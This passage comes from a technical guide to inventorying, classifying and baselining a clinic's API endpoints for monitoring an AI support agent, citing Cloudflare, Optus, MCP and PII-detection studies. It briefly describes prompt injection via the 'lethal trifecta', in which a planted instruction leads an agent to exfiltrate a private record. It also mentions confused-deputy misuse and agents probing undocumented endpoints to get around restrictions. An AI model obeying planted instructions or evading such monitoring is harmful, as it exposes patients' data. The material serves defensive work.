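Neither filter is perfect. Some web servers answer every unknown path with a 200 and the site's home page, so a scanner's guesses can look like successful requests. An endpoint that refuses everyone stays off the list, even though a later permissions change could open it. Cloudflare's minimum is a bigger problem for the clinic. It averages about two requests an hour, but a program that called GET /v1/export once a night would make only ten requests in ten days. The endpoint would stay off the list even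 though a single call could copy every patient record.

### Learning which parameters an endpoint takes

The path template doesn't show what a normal request looks like. If the owner has no OpenAPI specification for an endpoint, software can infer part of one from traffic by assuming that most successful requests are well formed. Cloudflare's schema learning, introduced in 2023, collects an endpoint's recent successful requests, sorts their parameters by position and type, and looks for what the values have in common. From lines 1 and 2, it might infer that the patient number is a whole number and that "fields" is a list of words. With more requests, it could also infer a range for the number and a set of permitted words.

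A rule inferred from a sample may block valid requests. Cloudflare gives the example of an engineer who sees a few timestamps written as whole numbers and requires that format, although the API also accepts ordinary written dates. Its software therefore adds a limit to a schema only after running a statistical test on the observed values. Cloudflare reports that it could estimate numeric limits with 99.9% confidence for most parameters, but does not report how many valid requests the resulting schemas rejected.

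The number of observations limits how reliable a learned rule can be. If 1,000 independent requests all contain a whole number, the 95% upper bound on the share of valid requests that contain something else is about 0.3%. The clinic's agent makes about 9,000 patient lookups a month, so a rule based on those 1,000 requests could still block up to 27 valid lookups a month. Patient numbers also grow over time, so a maximum learned today will be wrong once the clinic registers enough new patients, however many old requests the software has studied.

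Cloudflare's 2023 version learned parameters in the path and query string, and Cloudflare planned to add request bodies later. The 2023 version would have covered the clinic's lookups but not the patient number and slot in the body of POST /appointments. Cloudflare found that 94% of endpoints had at most one path parameter, but some had as many as 50 query parameters.

Agents weaken the assumption behind schema learning, because an agent with a general HTTP tool can compose a new combination of parameters for each task. If an agent discovers that "fields=all" returns the whole medical record, its calls with that parameter succeed and can become part of the learned schema. Someone who knows what the endpoint is for should review the schema before the clinic enforces it.

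### Subtracting the documented inventory

The last step compares two lists. If T is the set of endpoints found in traffic and D is the set in the inventory, then T − D contains the undocumented endpoints. The reverse difference, D − T, contains documented endpoints that received no recorded calls, which may be unused or may just be quiet. The six log lines give these results:

| Line | Result of the earlier steps | In the inventory? |
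|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | GET /patients/{var1} | Yes |
| 3 | GET /appointments | Yes |
| 4 | GET /v1/export | No |
| 5 | Not an API call | – |
| 6 | Junk | – |

POST /appointments is in D − T because nobody booked anything in these six lines.

The comparison has to ignore the names of placeholders, since the clinic's specification has {id} where the discovery software wrote {var1}, but it also has to check their types. If the old path were /patients/export, a comparison that ignored types would match it to /patients/{id} and wrongly treat it as documented. Checking types would prevent this match because the specification requires a whole number in that position.

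Invicti's *Shadow API detection checklist* (2026) lists some mismatches to look for: an endpoint that accepts POST although its documentation mentions only GET, traffic to version 1 of an API when the inventory contains only version 2, and calls that reach a service for which the gateway has no route. The last mismatch suggests that callers can bypass the gateway and its checks. Invicti sells security testing, and its checklist gives no measurements to support its advice, but each comparison is easy to make.

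A person still needs to review whatever remains, because a missing entry often means only that somebody forgot to update a file. Invicti recommends recording each endpoint's owner, the kind of data involved, the date of the last observed call and whether the endpoint is still supposed to exist. If the clinic doesn't know who owns GET /v1/export, it has nobody to ask whether switching off the endpoint would break anything.

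### How accurate passive discovery is

Cloudflare compared its 2023 classifier with the older system on its customers' domains. The number of endpoints did not change for about 46% of domains. About 15% gained between 1 and 50 endpoints, about 28% gained more than 50, and about 9% lost between 1 and 50. It is slightly unclear whether these changes are counts or percentages, because Cloudflare's post introduces the graph as a comparison by percentage of endpoints but describes the results as numbers of endpoints.

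These figures are Cloudflare's own, and they compare two of its systems without checking either against a verified list of endpoints. An extra endpoint could be a login endpoint that the old system missed or a web page that the new one misclassified. Dropping an endpoint could be a correction or a new mistake. Many of the additions are probably real, since the old system couldn't find endpoints outside sessions, but we can't determine from this comparison what share are.

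*BacAlarm* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that detects broken access control. Its first stage extracts endpoints from traffic with an algorithm based on Drain3. It isolates the API calls, masks variable parts such as identifiers and tokens, and produces a template for each endpoint. The researchers tested it on two open-source web applications, the note-taking program Memos and the social platform Humhub, and had a list of real endpoints to check the results against. Here, precision is the share of extracted endpoints that are real, and recall is the share of real endpoints that are extracted.

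| Application | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Memos | 95.7% | 95.8% |
| Humhub | 100% | 100% |

The closest of three general clustering methods were 1.3 and 5.8 percentage points lower in precision, and 8.3 and 11.1 points lower in recall. Two students and two software engineers created the reference labels by annotating the endpoints independently and then reconciling their answers, with guidance from three experts. The labelling took about 50 hours of expert time.

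The results are strong for cleanly recorded traffic, but two applications are too few to support the paper's conclusion that the method can replace manual work. The logs came from starting the applications and crawling them automatically, so they probably contained much less junk than a public server receives. The annotators also worked from API information extracted from the traffic, so the recall figures are weak evidence of how well the method finds endpoints that the crawler never reached.

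### Endpoints that nobody calls

Passive discovery can find an endpoint only if somebody calls it while the monitor is recording. If calls arrive independently at an average rate of λ a day, the chance of recording none in T days is

$$P(\text{no calls}) = e^{-\lambda T}$$

An endpoint that receives one call a year on average has a 92% chance of receiving none in a 30-day window. A job that runs on the same day every month has about a two in three chance of falling outside a ten-day window. An endpoint that nobody calls has a λ of zero, so no window is long enough to reveal it, and the clinic has to look for evidence other than traffic.

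Source code is often the best place to look. A scanner can search the clinic's repositories for route definitions, which connect a method and path to a function, and compare them with the inventory. Invicti points out that this can find an endpoint before anyone deploys it. But a route in a repository may belong to a service the clinic switched off years ago, and the code for a running service may be in a repository nobody thought to scan. The clinic may also have no source code for software it bought.

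The gateway's configuration shows which paths it forwards and to which service. It may not list every endpoint, because a single rule that forwards everything under /v1/ would cover the export without naming it. It also omits services that callers can reach without going through the gateway, so the clinic should check its cloud and container settings for other public addresses.

DNS, the system that translates host names into network addresses, can reveal forgotten servers. A record for test.clinic.example or api-v1.clinic.example is worth following up even if the project behind it ended long ago, though the record may point to nothing. DNS records don't contain paths, so they would not reveal GET /v1/export, which is on the same host as the clinic's current API. Nor would they reveal a server whose address was generated by a cloud company and never added to the clinic's own records.

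Active probing finds endpoints by sending requests and checking which ones get a response. A scanner can crawl the website and record the API calls its pages make, or it can try common paths such as /v1/export. This shows what an outsider can reach, which code and configuration alone can't show. Invicti notes that crawling works poorly for APIs with no web page in front of them, and guessing fails when a path has an unusual name or requires a particular parameter.

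Probing can also do damage. If a scanner sends GET /v1/export with a valid credential, it will download every patient's record, and a badly designed GET may change or delete data. The clinic can limit the risk by probing a copy of the service that contains invented patients. It could start probing the live service without a credential. A refusal at /v1/export and a 404 at a random path would suggest that the export exists. Some servers refuse every request without a credential before they check the path, so this test wouldn't work on them.

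### The Optus breach

Between 17 and 20 September 2022, an attacker obtained personal data on about 9.5 million current and former customers of Optus, an Australian telecommunications company. The data included names, dates of birth, addresses, and driving licence and passport details. The telecommunications regulator, ACMA, has taken Optus to the Federal Court, alleging that it failed to protect the data. ACMA attributes the breach to an API that Optus no longer used, according to descriptions of its court filing in *Optus and Medibank Data Breach Cases Allege Cyber Security Failures* (Abbott, 2024) and *ACMA says coding error to blame for Optus cyber attack* (Croft, 2024).

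| Date | What the regulator alleges |
|---|---|
| 2018 | A coding error makes the API's access controls ineffective |
| 2020 | Optus makes the API reachable from the internet through a subdomain |
| August 2021 | Optus finds and fixes the error on www.optus.com.au, but not on api.www.optus.com.au |
| September 2022 | An attacker sends requests to the unfixed host over three days and receives customer data |

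According to the filing, the subdomain "was not decommissioned despite the lack of any need for it". iTnews' *Optus breach allegedly enabled by access control coding error* reports that Optus took the endpoint offline on 21 September.

Optus accepts that an old coding error created the vulnerability but disputes other parts of this account. The regulator describes the attack as simple trial and error, whereas Optus told iTnews that the attacker imitated ordinary customers and rotated through tens of thousands of network addresses to avoid detection. Sinha (2024), in *Cyberattackers knew Optus systems, Australian telecom company tells court*, reports that the company's defence also rejects the claim that the attack required no advanced skills. The privacy regulator has brought a second case, announced in OAIC's *Australian Information Commissioner takes civil penalty action against Optus*,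 and alleges one breach of the law for each of the 9.5 million people affected (Insurance Journal, 2025). Both regulators' accounts are allegations.

If the API was as dormant as the regulator claims, passive discovery would have had little or nothing to find before the attack. Once the attack began, the endpoint would have been easy to detect. If each call returned one customer's record, taking 9.5 million records in three days would have required about 37 calls a second, enough to pass a 500-request minimum in 14 seconds. Rotating addresses would not have hidden this from a monitor that counted calls by endpoint. With 20,000 addresses, each would have averaged fewer than 500 calls over the three days, but the monitor would have counted them all together, on an endpoint that normally had no traffic.

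Finding the endpoint before the attack would have required other evidence. A DNS review could have found the subdomain, and a check of the network configuration in 2020 could have shown that an unused API was about to become public. Optus probably had its best opportunity in August 2021, when it knew what the error was and could have searched for every other host with the same access control code.

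The Optus case is also a reason to keep the host name in each inventory entry. Cloudflare can merge the same operation on several compatible subdomains into one entry, which makes sense when us-api.example.com and de-api.example.com run identical code. At Optus, two hosts offered the same API with different protection. An inventory that merged them could have shown a single endpoint that appeared to be repaired.

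### New endpoints from generated code

A coding agent can add endpoints faster than people update the inventory. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to let the clinic's receptionist download the day's patient list. The agent writes a route, GET /patients/daily-list, and a button that calls it. The feature works, so the developer accepts the change without noticing that the OpenAPI file doesn't list the route.

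Some web frameworks make this easier to overlook. In Ruby on Rails, for example, the single line "resources :patients" defines routes for listing, reading, creating, changing and deleting patients. A coding agent asked only to let staff read a record might also define a route for deleting one. That route does nothing without code to handle the request, but the agent may well write that too, because tutorials usually present the operations together.

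Human developers make the same mistakes, and a framework that generates the specification from the code can keep the two consistent. The argument that agents make the problem worse is based on how fast they write code and how little of it people review, not on a count of undocumented endpoints. Whichever wrote the code, the clinic can have the framework list all its routes before each release and stop the release if any are missing from the inventory. Invicti recommends this kind of check, which finds new endpoints even if nobody ever calls them.

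### Unregistered MCP servers

An MCP server is an interface too, so it belongs in the inventory. Developers can easily set one up without telling anyone. A clinic developer might run one on a laptop, give it a credential for the clinic's API and connect it to a personal assistant. If the developer copies paths from old code, one of the server's tools could call the forgotten endpoint GET /v1/export.

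Ordinary path templating handles MCP badly. When an agent reaches an MCP server over HTTP, it typically sends all its tool calls as POST requests to one path, such as /mcp, with the tool's name in the body. A tool that lists free appointments and a tool that exports every patient record would both appear as POST /mcp. The 0.3 threshold in the clinic's log produced the same error, but here no threshold can correct it. Discovery software has to read the body and treat each tool as a separate operation.

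An MCP server on the same machine as the agent may not use the network for tool calls. The agent's software can start the server as a local program and exchange messages with it directly, so a network monitor records nothing until the server calls an outside API.

The clinic therefore has to look for MCP servers in several places. On the network, it can search readable traffic for the standard messages that list or call tools. On staff computers, it can check the configuration files where agent software stores its MCP connections, and use kernel-level tracing to detect when an agent starts a local server. At the API, a credential that arrives from an unfamiliar address or with a new TLS fingerprint may belong to an unregistered server. The clinic can then compare what it finds with a list of approved servers and their tools, as it does for endpoints.

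A discovery product can also exclude traffic from the infrastructure an agent runs on. Cloudflare does not count requests that come directly from a Cloudflare Worker, a program that runs on Cloudflare's own network. If an agent runs as a Worker and calls the clinic's API directly, it could call an undocumented endpoint thousands of times, and none of those requests would count towards getting the endpoint listed.

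### False entries from exploratory requests

An agent that can send its own HTTP requests may guess at endpoints. If a patient asks to cancel an appointment and the agent has no tool for it, it might try DELETE /appointments/881, then POST /appointments/881/cancel, then POST /cancel. Many APIs use such paths, but the clinic's API has none of them.

Yang and colleagues had a similar problem when they used a language model to generate test traffic. They gave the model descriptions of real endpoints but still had to filter out requests that produced errors such as 400 or 404, which they treated as hallucinations. An agent with no description of the API would presumably guess wrong more often.

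Without such a filter, if 1% of the agent's 10,000 monthly sessions each included a different invented path, discovery would add 100 false entries a month to the clinic's list of four real endpoints. Counting only successful requests removes most of the false entries, provided the server returns an error for unknown paths. Requiring a minimum number of requests per path removes most of the rest, but also removes rarely used real endpoints.

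The clinic can avoid this trade-off by separating the inventory from the search for misbehaviour. It can leave failed guesses out of the inventory but keep them in the log, since a long run of them may show that an agent is confused or is looking for a way around its restrictions. It should review a successful call to an undocumented endpoint the first time it happens, without waiting for the 500th. If the agent guesses /v1/export and receives a 200 response with 2 megabytes of patient data, the clinic can identify a forgotten endpoint and a possible breach from that one log line.

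## Classifying endpoints by the harm a call can do

The clinic's inventory now lists four endpoints, and a wrong call to one could do far more harm than a wrong call to another. A common shortcut is to mark the dangerous ones "sensitive", usually because their replies contain personal data. That would cover GET /patients/{id} but miss POST /appointments, which an agent could use to fill every free slot for a month. The single label mixes up four questions:

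| Question | POST /appointments | GET /v1/export |
|---|---|---|
| What data does it return? | Confirmation of one booking | Every patient's record |
| What does it change, and can anyone undo it? | Takes a slot; staff can cancel it | Nothing |
| Who can reach it? | Any patient, through the agent | Anyone with a working credential |
| Which business process does it belong to? | Booking | None, since the clinic dropped its reporting program |

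Discovery products can provide some of the information for this classification. Traceable, for example, shows whether each endpoint is internal or external, requires authentication, and handles sensitive data.

NIST SP 800-228 (Chandramouli and Butcher) offers classes for two of the four questions. It sorts APIs by exposure (public, partner or private) and suggests levels of data sensitivity, such as public, internal, confidential and restricted. Its taxonomy has no class for what a call changes, although it warns elsewhere about calls that send text messages, charge credit cards or create fake orders that staff have to remove.

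An agent can make an endpoint more exposed than it appears. Even if GET /patients/{id} is a private endpoint that only the clinic's own software can call, that software includes the support agent, which acts on messages from anyone who opens the chat window. Chandramouli and Butcher use the established term "confused deputy" for a privileged program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. The clinic should therefore treat the endpoint as reachable by patients and anyone else whose text the agent reads.

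The process label lets the clinic count related calls together. If the clinic later adds POST /v2/appointments, a limit on bookings should cover both versions, because they use the same slots.

### Detecting sensitive data

Software can label an endpoint's data by examining a sample of its replies. The cheapest method is to look for values with a known shape, such as 16 digits, and then apply a checksum where one exists. Payment card numbers use the Luhn check. Starting from the second-last digit and moving left, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds up all the digits. The total for a valid number is a multiple of 10. Here is the check on a number that payment companies publish for testing:

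```
Card number        4 0 1 2   8 8 8 8   8 8 8 8   1 8 8 1
After doubling     8 0 2 2   7 8 7 8   7 8 7 8   2 8 7 1
Sum of each four      12        30        30        18     total 90
```

If someone mistypes the last digit as 2, the total becomes 91 and the number fails.

One random number in ten also passes the Luhn check. Suppose each booking at the clinic has a random 16-digit reference. A rule that labels an endpoint as card data after a single match would have a 99.5% chance (1 − 0.9⁵⁰) of mislabelling GET /appointments within 50 references. Checking what share of a field's values pass works much better. Nearly every value in a real card field passes, compared with about a tenth of the booking references, so 20 or 30 values are enough to tell them apart.

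Some detectors skip the checksum. *Veil-Then-Reveal* (2026), a system for hiding personal data from chatbots, includes a pattern that matches any run of 13 to 19 digits. Many APIs write times as milliseconds since 1970, which currently takes 13 digits, so this pattern would match every such timestamp. The system gives the pattern a lower confidence score (0.50) than one that requires separators between groups of four digits (0.60). Such scores can be mistaken for probabilities. *Hardening x402* (2026), a paper on payments by agents, points out that the scores in Presidio, Microsoft's open-source toolkit for finding personal data, are weights set by each rule or model, so a score of 0.85 doesn't mean that the detector is right 85% of the time.

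Field names are the next source of evidence, and they are especially useful for dates, which appear in almost every reply from a booking system. Presidio's recogniser flags dates of every kind, so *SurrogateShield* (2026) measured its precision on birth dates at only 51%. A field called "date_of_birth" shows that the value is a birth date, if the developer named it accurately. Endpoints found through traffic may have no name for a value in the path. Cloudflare notes that its generated placeholders, such as {var1}, carry no meaning, so {var1} could stand for a patient number or a room number.

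Named-entity recognition uses a model trained on labelled sentences to mark the names of people, places and organisations in running text. It can find "R. Amsel" in a receptionist's note, where no pattern would work. A language-model classifier takes the field's name, its position in the reply and a few values, and returns the kind of data and whom it concerns. It may recognise that "sister will collect the results" reveals something about a patient's health, even though the sentence contains no name or number.

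### How accurate the detectors are

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Presidio with a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 100 tidy synthetic texts and 560 untidy ones, with features such as typos, abbreviations and missing punctuation. *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification* (2026) tested Presidio and BERT, an older and smaller kind of language model, on clinical notes. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) ran OpenAI's privacy filter on the 100 synthetic samples that come with it. Precision and recall in this table are based on items of personal data instead of sessions.

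| Test text | Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy synthetic text | Presidio | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Tidy synthetic text | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| Untidy synthetic text | Presidio | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Untidy synthetic text | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Clinical notes | Presidio | 0.61 | 0.91 |
| Clinical notes | BERT | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| OpenAI's 100 samples | OpenAI's privacy filter | 0.62 | 0.63 |

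The rows can't be ranked against each other because the tests cover different kinds of data and score them differently. Zafar and Nowaczyk, for instance, count a detection as correct if it overlaps the right words and has the right type, which raises every detector's score. Still, BERT's result suggests that a model trained for one kind of text can do much better than a general tool.

Recall also differs widely between types of data, which the averages don't show. On untidy text, Presidio's recall was 1.00 for US social security numbers but 0.70 for card numbers. Qwen's recall for card numbers fell from 1.00 to 0.54, mostly because it labelled them as social security numbers. Recall on real documents also varies by product. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four detectors on 1,773 documents and found that recall for social security numbers was 0.97 for Presidio, 0.93 for Google, 0.77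 for Amazon and 0.70 for Microsoft's Azure service.

Presidio matched none of the 23 card numbers in *PIIBench* (2026), which requires an exact match of both type and boundaries. One possible reason is that test sets often contain invented card numbers, most of which would fail the Luhn check. If so, Presidio correctly ignored them, and the score is a poor guide to how well it would detect real card numbers.

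The worst failures may be on the most sensitive data. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, Presidio found 7% of the items in the highest sensitivity tier, compared with 74% for GPT-4.1 and 77% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Large models are slow, however. In the clinical study, Presidio processed 4,931 words a second, while a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen processed 8. The 2-megabyte reply from GET /v1/export might contain 350,000 words, which would take Presidio about 70 seconds and the large Qwen model about 12 hours. The clinic can avoid most of this processing time by having a large model label each field from a small sample, then using those labels for live traffic.

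None of the studies in the table used API replies, so the clinic should check a few hundred of its own fields by hand, including plenty of harmless ones, before relying on any detector. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) warns that detectors with good benchmark scores can still flag too much benign traffic, so it compares detectors at a fixed false positive rate of 0.1% on ordinary chat messages.

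### Errors typical of API replies

Suppose GET /appointments returns this for a taken slot:

```
{"slot": "2026-11-17T10:00",
 "ref": "9000718200531943",
 "patient": {"id": 4821, "contact": {"phone": "555 0142"}},
 "site": {"contact": {"phone": "555 0100"}},
 "notes": "Sister will collect the results"}
```

The booking reference happens to pass the Luhn check. A detector that also checks the first digits would reject it as a card number, because the major card networks don't issue numbers beginning with 9.

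The two phone numbers have the same field name and format, but one belongs to a patient and the other to the clinic. The detector needs the whole path, "patient.contact.phone", to tell them apart. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* found a similar problem in the four products it tested, whose address and telephone detectors don't distinguish a person's home details from their employer's.

Nested fields can also be missing from the sample. If one reply in 200 contains an "insurance" object, a sample of 100 replies has about a 61% chance (0.995¹⁰⁰) of missing it. Schema learning has the same limit, so the detector should check each new field before anyone assumes it is harmless.

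The clinic also can't tell what data an endpoint returns from what appears on screen, because responses often contain more than the page displays. In *The Tragedy of Convenience*, Danish, Acharya and colleagues (2026) studied private links that companies send by text message. At 84 services, they found more personal data beyond the page that first opened, some of it in API responses. An agent receives the whole response, including the parts a web page would hide.

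The clinic can keep its labels in the API specification. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend that developers annotate each field there with its type, such as personal, health or payment card data, and mark it as public or internal. The gateway can then log sensitive data as it passes, remove internal fields from replies to outside callers, or block unusually large transfers. Chandramouli and Butcher class these annotations as an advanced measure. Their basic measure is an inventory of each API's specification, owner and runtime information, such as traffic volume and error rates. They also recommend data-discovery tools for the first round of labelling and for later checks. Those checks could catch health information in a "notes" field that a developer had marked as public.

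### What a call changes

An endpoint's HTTP method is an unreliable guide to its effect because not every developer follows the usual convention. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend following it, but acknowledge that some operations don't fit. A developer may use POST for a search with many conditions, or to keep a patient's name out of the web address, where it could end up in logs. GraphQL, a query language for APIs, puts both reads and changes in the body of a request, and Chandramouli and Butcher list it as using only POST. A detector that treated every POST as a change would wrongly flag these searches and GraphQL reads.

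The opposite error, treating a call that changes data as read-only, is more dangerous. Opening a link sends a GET request, which may be all it takes for a "confirm your appointment" link in a text message to change a booking. An agent that follows such a link just to see where it leads would confirm the appointment.

A more reliable method is to call each endpoint on a test copy with invented patients, compare the database before and after, and use a dummy messaging service to catch any texts or emails. This test could miss a change that happens only with a particular parameter, so the clinic should also search the code for database writes and outgoing messages.

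Whether anyone can undo the change is a separate matter. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) describes an agent that books a trip on a €1,500 budget. It reserves a €900 flight and a €700 hotel at the same time, and both calls succeed. After finding that the total is over budget, it cancels the hotel, but the flight is non-refundable. In another of the paper's examples, a company withdraws an offer after a supplier has acted on it. The withdrawal succeeds but doesn't reverse what the supplier did.

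A useful reversibility label records who can undo a change, how long they have, and what remains afterwards. For POST /appointments, a receptionist can cancel a wrong booking in minutes, but only before the appointment time. The agent can't cancel it because the clinic's API has no endpoint for that. An endpoint that only reads data needs no reversibility label for the database, but the data label has to account for the harm of a leak, because nobody can recall a leaked record.

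### MCP's read-only and destructive hints

Since March 2025, MCP has let a server's author label each tool's effects with four predefined yes-or-no hints. A blog post from the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explains the hints' meanings and the cautious defaults that apply when the author omits a hint. The last column gives accurate values for the clinic's "book a check-up" tool.

| Hint | Meaning if true | Default | "Book a check-up" |
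|---|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False | False |
| destructiveHint | Its changes may destroy something, not only add to it | True | False |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False | False |
| openWorldHint | It deals with outside people or systems | True | False |

A booking adds an entry and deletes nothing, so marking the tool as non-destructive is correct, but the agent could still use it to fill the whole diary. Trofimov and Novikov also point out that none of the hints covers whether anyone can reverse a change. Repeating a deletion can be safe, since the second attempt does nothing more, but the deletion can still be permanent.

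The larger problem is that the server's author writes the hints and nothing in the protocol verifies them. A tool marked as read-only can still delete files. Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, a reference page for the protocol's C# software kit, therefore warns client developers never to base decisions about using a tool on hints from untrusted servers.

Mistakes are probably common even among honest authors. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 19,200 tool descriptions with the code behind them and judged 9.93% to be inconsistent. In one example, a tool that offers to search local files first makes the folder open to every user of the computer. Many of the mismatches are less alarming, since the most common kind was a description that overstated what the code could do. The figure is only indirect evidence of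 how often hints are wrong, because a language model made the judgments and the study covers descriptions instead of hints.

Many tool authors provide no hints. Trofimov and Novikov collected 98,291 tools from servers in MCP's official registry, and 26% had none. One publisher supplied 45% of the tools and filled in every hint on all of them. Excluding that publisher, 47% had none. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) found no hints on 59% of 2,766 tools, and each server had annotated either all of its tools or none. The 47% and 59% figures are a better guide than the 26% to what the clinic would find on a typical server.

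Only 3.1% of the tools in the larger census declared a destructive operation, but agents often use tools that directly modify outside systems. Stein's analysis of 177,436 tools, which *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026) cites, found that such tools grew from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

The clinic can still use hints from a server it doesn't know, but only to raise a tool's risk rating. If the author marks a tool as destructive, the clinic can accept that, since a wrong hint leads at most to an unnecessary check. The clinic should keep the cautious default for a tool marked as read-only until it has tested the tool.

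### Combining the labels into a risk tier

The clinic can put data and effects on a common scale:

| Level | Data returned (D) | Change made (E) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about patients | None |
| 1 | Schedules, or names alone | Staff can undo it in minutes |
| 2 | Contact details | Undoing it takes a backup or leaves some loss |
| 3 | One patient's health data | Permanent harm to one patient |
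| 4 | Many patients' health data | Permanent harm to many patients |

The other two labels adjust the result:

$$T = \max(D, E) + B - R$$

B is 1 if repeating the call could exhaust something the business process depends on, such as free slots, and 0 otherwise. R is 1 if only a few named staff can make the call and no agent has a credential for it. The result stays between 0 and 4.

| Endpoint | D | E | B | R | Tier |
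|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GET /appointments | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| POST /appointments | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| GET /patients/{id} | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| GET /v1/export | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |

The formula takes the larger of D and E because a low score on one doesn't offset a high score on the other. If the clinic averaged them, booking a slot and exporting every patient's record would both score 2.

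The tier for GET /patients/{id} reflects the most data it can return. A call with "fields=name,phone" returns only contact details, so a gateway with field labels could score that call as 2. The clinic can later use the tiers to decide how readily a call should trigger an alert.

People may disagree about the levels, so the definitions need examples. *REDACT* reports 90.5% agreement on the sensitivity tier of an item, but a κ of only 0.25. κ measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 87% agreement, probably because most items belonged to the same tier.

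### Low-risk endpoints that disclose more together

Suppose GET /appointments lists the patient number and doctor for each taken slot, but no names, phone numbers or notes. The clinic then adds GET /names/{id}, which returns only a name, so that the agent can greet patients without opening their records. Both endpoints are in tier 1. The first returns "patient 4821, Tuesday at 10, oncology" and the second returns "4821, R. Amsel". An agent that calls both learns that R. Amsel is seeing a cancer specialist, and it can match everyone else booked that day to their doctor in the same way. The combined data belongs at level 4.

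The clinic can look for such pairs by finding endpoints that share an identifier, combining their fields and applying the data label to the result. The clinic could do this by hand for four endpoints, but 400 endpoints form 79,800 pairs. *Rethinking Broken Object Level Authorization Attacks Under Zero Trust Principle* (2025) describes BolaZ, a tool that links endpoints through the resource identifiers that pass between them. BolaZ found 87% of the links in its test applications, with one false positive. That would narrow the search considerably, though the missed links could include a dangerous one.

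Harmful combinations can also span several APIs. The MCP project's post describes what the programmer Simon Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send information out. An agent with all three can read a planted instruction, fetch a private record and send it to an attacker. The danger of a tool that searches emails may therefore depend on which other tools the agent has in the same session.

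The clinic therefore needs a tier for each session as well as for each endpoint. After every call, it can combine the fields the agent has received so far and recalculate D. If the agent has matched a day's appointments with the patients' names, the session would move from tier 1 to tier 4, even though no single call was above tier 1.

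## Building a baseline of normal calls

A session's tier measures how much harm the session could do. To judge whether it is also unusual, the clinic needs a baseline, a statistical description of normal traffic. The clinic has to decide whose traffic to describe, which features to measure and how much history to use. These decisions can matter more than the formula that produces the final score.

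### Whose behaviour to describe

The broadest baseline covers a whole endpoint. `GET /v1/export` normally receives no calls, so a baseline for that endpoint would flag the first one, whoever sent it. `GET /patients/{id}` is harder to baseline because the agent and the nightly script both call it. A baseline for each credential separates the two programs if they use different credentials. A baseline for each agent also works when one agent holds several credentials, and a baseline for each agent version separates traffic before an update from traffic after it.

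Hirschberg (2026) warns in *AI Workload Baseline and Drift Detection* against attaching a baseline to something short-lived. He is chief technology officer of ARMO, which sells security software for Kubernetes, a system that runs programs as many interchangeable copies. A copy may last only minutes or hours, but learning its normal behaviour takes hours or days, so a monitor that profiles each copy spends most of its time learning. Hirschberg recommends one profile for the program, which every new copy inherits. Each new copy of the agent may also have a new network address, so the clinic should avoid baselines for individual addresses.

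Finer divisions leave less data for each baseline. If the clinic divided the agent's 10,000 monthly sessions by three kinds of task, four agent versions and 24 hours of the day, it would have 288 baselines with an average of 35 sessions each.

Building a separate baseline for each task may still be worthwhile. According to *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026), an agent can behave consistently within one task without following a coherent strategy across tasks. A baseline that pools bookings with questions about test results could therefore be too loose to detect abnormal calls in either.

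A peer group instead pools callers that should behave alike, such as the support agents of 50 clinics that use the same software. The risk is making the group too broad. *ProvAgent* (Yan, An and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in operating-system logs, where some detectors put all running programs in one category. That category includes cat, which mostly reads files, and nginx, a web server that mostly uses the network. The paper attributes many false alarms to such groupings. A peer group called "AI agents" would have the same fault if it combined a clinic's support agent with one that analyses thousands of records for research.

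### Features and windows

The clinic could start with six features:

| Feature | What a departure can reveal | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calls per hour | A runaway loop or a bulk download | Rises on any busy day |
| Distinct records read | An agent working through other patients' records | Booking for a family also takes several records |
| Bytes returned | An export, or "fields=all" on an ordinary lookup | Small thefts stay within the normal range |
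| Share of errors | Guesses at endpoints or permissions | Unstable in short sessions |
| Parameter values | A value or combination that nobody has used before | Many new values are harmless |
| Hour of day | Calls when no patient is writing | Some agents have legitimate night work |

Counting distinct records is especially useful for agents, because an agent may repeat a failed call. Ten attempts to open patient 4821's record count as ten calls but only one record. Error shares need a minimum number of calls, because one error in a three-call booking is already 33%.

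A December 2024 white paper from Akamai, which sells API security software, lists similar features, including response codes, the amount of data each user retrieves and the location of the user's address. The paper gives no measured recall or false positive rate.

The clinic also has to choose a time window for counting each feature. If an agent reads one record every ten minutes, a five-minute count never exceeds 1, but a 24-hour count reaches 144. However, a burst of 2,000 reads could finish long before the clinic adds up the day's total. Running both counts takes little computation and covers both cases.

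The training period, the stretch of past traffic that the baseline describes, should be long enough to include the ordinary cycles of the business. One week covers every day of the week, but it may miss the rush for flu vaccinations or the quiet days around a public holiday.

### Quantile thresholds and robust scores

Suppose the clinic counts the distinct patient records the agent reads in each session. The simplest threshold is a quantile, a value that only a chosen share α of the baseline sessions exceed:

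$$\theta_\alpha = \min\{x : F(x) \ge 1-\alpha\}$$

F(x) is the share of baseline sessions that read x records or fewer. The detector flags a session that reads more than θ records, where θ is chosen so that F(θ) is at least 1 − α. With α = 0.001, it would flag at most about 10 of the clinic's 10,000 monthly sessions if the traffic stayed the same. The clinic can set the false positive rate almost directly by choosing α, provided nearly all of the baseline sessions were harmless. Each extra feature with its own threshold adds alerts, and six features at 0.1% could flag up to 60 sessions a month.

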